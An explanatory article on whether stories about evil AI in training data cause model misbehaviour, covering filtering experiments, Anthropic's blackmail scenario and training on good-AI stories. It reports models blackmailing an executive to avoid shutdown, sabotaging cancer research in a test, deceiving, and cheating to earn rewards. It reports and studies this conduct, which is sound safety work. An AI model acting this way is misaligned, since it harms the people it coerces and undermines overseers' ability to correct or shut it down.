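Science fiction from the web is scattered across the training text, so it resembles the examples added throughout training more than those added at the end. This makes stories about AI behaving badly look less harmful than the headline result suggests. But the filtered model is a more direct test, because the researchers removed text that people had really written. Filtering reduced misaligned choices by 14 points. After post-training the difference was about 4 points, or about 10 when the instructions began by telling the model that it was an AI assistant.

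A model that ignored the content of every question would score 50%, and so would one that always chose the first answer, because the researchers asked each question with the answers in both orders. A model that ignored the content of four questions in five, and chose the misaligned answer to a quarter of the rest, would score 45%. The ordinary model's 45% therefore does not show that it had learned a consistent picture of AIs as villains. The scores of 60% and 67% for the late additions are harder to explain by guessing.

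Tice and colleagues acknowledge that choosing between two written answers is much simpler than acting over many steps, which their models were too weak to do. They also trained only one model of each kind, because a single run took about 20,000 hours of computing on an advanced chip. A second model trained on the same text might have scored a few points higher or lower, which casts some doubt on the six-point rise but hardly any on the fall from 45% to 9%.

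### Blackmail at Summit Bridge

In 2025 Anthropic published experiments in which larger models, able to act over many steps, worked as agents for fictional businesses. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026) describes the best-known experiment, set at a company called Summit Bridge. The model monitors the company's email, which reveals that an executive, Kyle Johnson, is about to shut it down and is having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each threatened to expose him in 96% of runs, and GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta each did so in 80%.

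The experimenters gave the model a goal, a threat to that goal and a secret to use against the man responsible, so these results do not measure how often AI systems blackmail people in ordinary use. According to the original report, parts of which appear in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), Anthropic knew of no real case of this kind.

The scenario resembles the plot of *2001*, in which HAL turns on a crew who plan to disconnect it. A model that had learned how such stories continue could produce a threat for that reason alone. The 2025 report attributed the behaviour to "deliberate strategic reasoning" rather than confusion. Both explanations can be true, because a model that continues a story about a scheming computer will also write the computer's strategic reasoning.

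The models' written reasoning does not show whether fiction influenced their behaviour. In one example, a model whose assigned goal was to serve American interests reasoned that it could no longer do so after being decommissioned, and so had to prevent this. That could be a line from a film, but it is also the argument from instrumental convergence, which a model might apply to its situation without drawing on fiction.

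### Three explanations from Anthropic

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, investigated why Claude 4 models had behaved this way. They considered three hypotheses.

1. The training meant to make Claude helpful, honest and harmless had accidentally rewarded such behaviour.
2. Claude had picked up the behaviour from other training, such as training to solve difficult tasks, and carried it over to situations like this one.
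3. The safety training had gaps, so in an unfamiliar situation Claude fell back on what it had learned in pretraining.

They concluded that the third was largely responsible. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training was conversations with a user, but in the blackmail test the model worked on its own and could send emails. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account for the public, adds that when researchers ran a reduced version of the post-training on a smaller model, its misbehaviour fell slightly and then levelled off. If post-training had been the source, the misbehaviour should have risen.

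In a separate test, the researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4 an opportunity to sabotage cancer research and varied the AI's name in the scenario. The model sabotaged the research much more often when the AI had a randomly chosen name instead of "Claude". Kutasov and colleagues think the model treats the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story, and that a different name separates it from the well-behaved character it learned to play in safety training. The result fits this explanation, but misbehaviour was still fairly common under the name Claude, and the comparison does not show where the model got its idea of how other AIs behave.

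Pretraining text contains much besides stories about machines. HAL never blackmails anyone, but many people in crime novels and court reports do, often because someone threatens their position. A model could have learned from these texts that an employee at risk of losing their job might use a secret for blackmail. The evidence that the behaviour came from pretraining is therefore stronger than the evidence that it came from science fiction.

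### What the good stories did

If Claude had learned to expect bad behaviour from AIs, stories about good ones might change that expectation. Kutasov and colleagues had a language model write stories about an AI that follows Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of the values it wants Claude to have. The stories were not about blackmail or the other tests. They trained one model on 14 million tokens of these stories and then on ordinary conversations, and another on the conversations alone. The model trained on the stories misbehaved significantly less.

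In a larger experiment, the rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%. The training text combined stories with documents explaining the constitution, so the fall cannot be attributed to the stories alone. To measure the stories' effect separately, the researchers added about 12,000 of them to the documents. Rates of blackmail and other misbehaviour were between 1.3 and 3 times lower than with the documents alone. Many of the added stories showed an AI staying calm in an ordinary difficult conversation and described what it was thinking. The researchers do not know whether these details mattered or whether any stories about kind and ethical AIs would have worked.

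Tice and colleagues also tried adding long stories about admirable AIs, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a loyal AI companion, but these worked much less well than their documents about specific dilemmas. They suggest that too much of a novel is plot and scenery, and that their small models may have been unable to apply a lesson from a river journey to a question about shutdown. Anthropic's stories may have worked better because they explained the AI's decisions and were used to train larger models.

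Even where good stories about AI worked, their success does not prove that bad stories caused the problem. Anthropic also reduced misbehaviour without stories about AI, by training Claude on conversations in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and Claude gave careful advice. Three million tokens of these conversations worked as well as a much larger set of examples in which the AI resisted temptation and explained why. Those examples had cut misbehaviour from 22% to about 3%, averaged over three tests. The success of the advice conversations does not prove that Claude had been learning from bad advice, and the same reasoning applies to stories.

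According to Anthropic, no Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, has blackmailed anyone in the test. That is a large improvement, but a model can do well on one test and badly elsewhere. After training on similar scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never resorted to blackmail, yet it misbehaved in unfamiliar scenarios more often than later models. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports that models from several companies still engaged in sabotage and deception in simulations of other kinds of work.

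### How the explanation became a headline

Anthropic described the cause of the behaviour in three different ways. On X, it wrote that it believed the original source was "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". Such text includes novels and film reviews, as well as news reports and essays by AI safety researchers. In the technical paper, Kutasov and colleagues wrote that the model "most likely learned" its expectations of AIs from science fiction stories. The public explanation traced the behaviour to the pretrained model and did not mention science fiction.

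Journalists usually reported the most striking version and left out the uncertainty. The Next Web reported that Anthropic had "traced" the behaviour to science fiction, and illustrated this with Reddit threads about Skynet and fan fiction about HAL. Leistner's *Anthropic says ‘evil AI’ stories were responsible for Claude’s blackmail attempts* gave fictional stories as the reason, although it quoted the broader statement from X. Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026) quoted both the statement and the technical paper, including the words "most likely". Its headline fairly summarises what Anthropic's researchers suspected but had not demonstrated.

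IFLScience's *Anthropic thinks their chatbot chooses evil* reported that Claude was more likely to attempt blackmail under another name, but the researchers had measured the name's effect in the test about sabotaging cancer research.

The Next Web was more careful further down its article, where it called the explanation plausible but possibly incomplete and pointed out that the executive would be no better off if the threat came from a machine imitating a story. The harm is the same either way, but the cause still matters to anyone trying to prevent it. If the model is imitating a story, a test that resembles a thriller may exaggerate how badly it would behave in an ordinary office, whereas if it is reasoning from its goal, the ordinary setting would offer no protection.

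### Separating films from everything else

To find out how much science fiction affects AI behaviour, researchers would have to remove it from the training data and keep the rest of the discussion of AI. Tice and colleagues removed both, and the documents they added mixed fiction with other writing. In its experiments, Anthropic trained models on stories about AI behaving well, but those models had already trained on stories about AI behaving badly.

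A better experiment would train four models: one on ordinary text, one without fiction about AI, one without other writing about AI, and one without either. Suppose they made misaligned choices 45%, 43%, 33% and 31% of the time, where the middle two figures are invented. Removing fiction alone would then lower the rate by 2 points and removing the other writing alone would lower it by 12, so films and novels would be a minor cause. The opposite result is just as possible. The experiment would also need to replace the removed text with similar amounts of unrelated text, and train several models of each kind to measure how much the rate varies by chance.

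The effect of films would still be difficult to isolate. A language model trained only on text learns about *The Terminator* from scripts, reviews, jokes and arguments about whether it could happen. Even a nonfiction essay that mentions Skynet to dismiss it repeats the plot.

### How much does pretraining matter?

Critics told the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, that publishing a story about dangerous AI could help create it. In *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy*, written before Tice's study, the group argues that post-training influences a model much more than pretraining does. Claude trained on many stories about murderous robots, yet it mostly behaves like the assistant Anthropic trained it to be.

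The group cites an earlier Anthropic experiment in which researchers trained Claude on invented documents claiming that it often cheated to earn higher scores. Claude began to cheat more, but simple post-training removed most of the effect. A reader of the group's article replied that a model might still fall back on characters from pretraining in situations that post-training had not covered. Kutasov's team later reached the same conclusion about the blackmail.

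The effect of Tice and colleagues' late additions outlasted post-training, which weakens the group's case. However, they did not use reinforcement learning on difficult tasks, in which a model tries many approaches and training strengthens those that succeed. AI Futures Project expects this kind of training to shape future systems more than pretraining does. The July attack on Hugging Face fits that expectation better than it fits a theory about stories, because OpenAI found that training had reinforced elaborate cheating. Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that good stories would stop a model from learning to cheat when cheating is rewarded.

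Other critics think that a capable enough machine would discover the dangerous strategies for itself. A science fiction writer commenting on Transformer's article argued that instrumental convergence would lead real machines to resist shutdown, as it often does in fiction. In the discussion of Turner's post, reproduced in *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI*, the commenter Raemon expected a very capable AI to arrive at such behaviour even if nothing in its training text had suggested it. Turner replied that he was not trying to keep machines ignorant of deception. He was concerned that descriptions of deceptive AIs might make a model more likely to deceive.

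Turner's evidence included a ranking of training texts by how much they influenced a model's answer. The top text was about HAL, but another commenter thought the second showed that the model understood self-preservation without fictional examples. If so, removing *2001* from the training text would not remove the idea, although it might still weaken the association between that idea and AI.

### Should people stop telling these stories?

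Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, worried that people would use Turner's theory to silence those who warn about AI. He asked Turner to make clear that the remedy was to change how companies train models, not what people write. Turner agreed to add a note saying so. He did not want pessimists to censor themselves, and doubted that their silence would make a noticeable difference among trillions of tokens of training data. One commenter added that it was too late anyway, because works like *2001* had already been published.

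The experiments support letting writers continue to write about dangerous AI. In Tice's study, adding examples of AI behaving well worked better than filtering out discussion of AI, and a company can add them without anyone else's cooperation. Adding them lowered average scores on tests of general ability by two to four percentage points. Filtering out warnings could make a model less useful to researchers looking for deception in other AI systems, because the model may learn less about what deception looks like.
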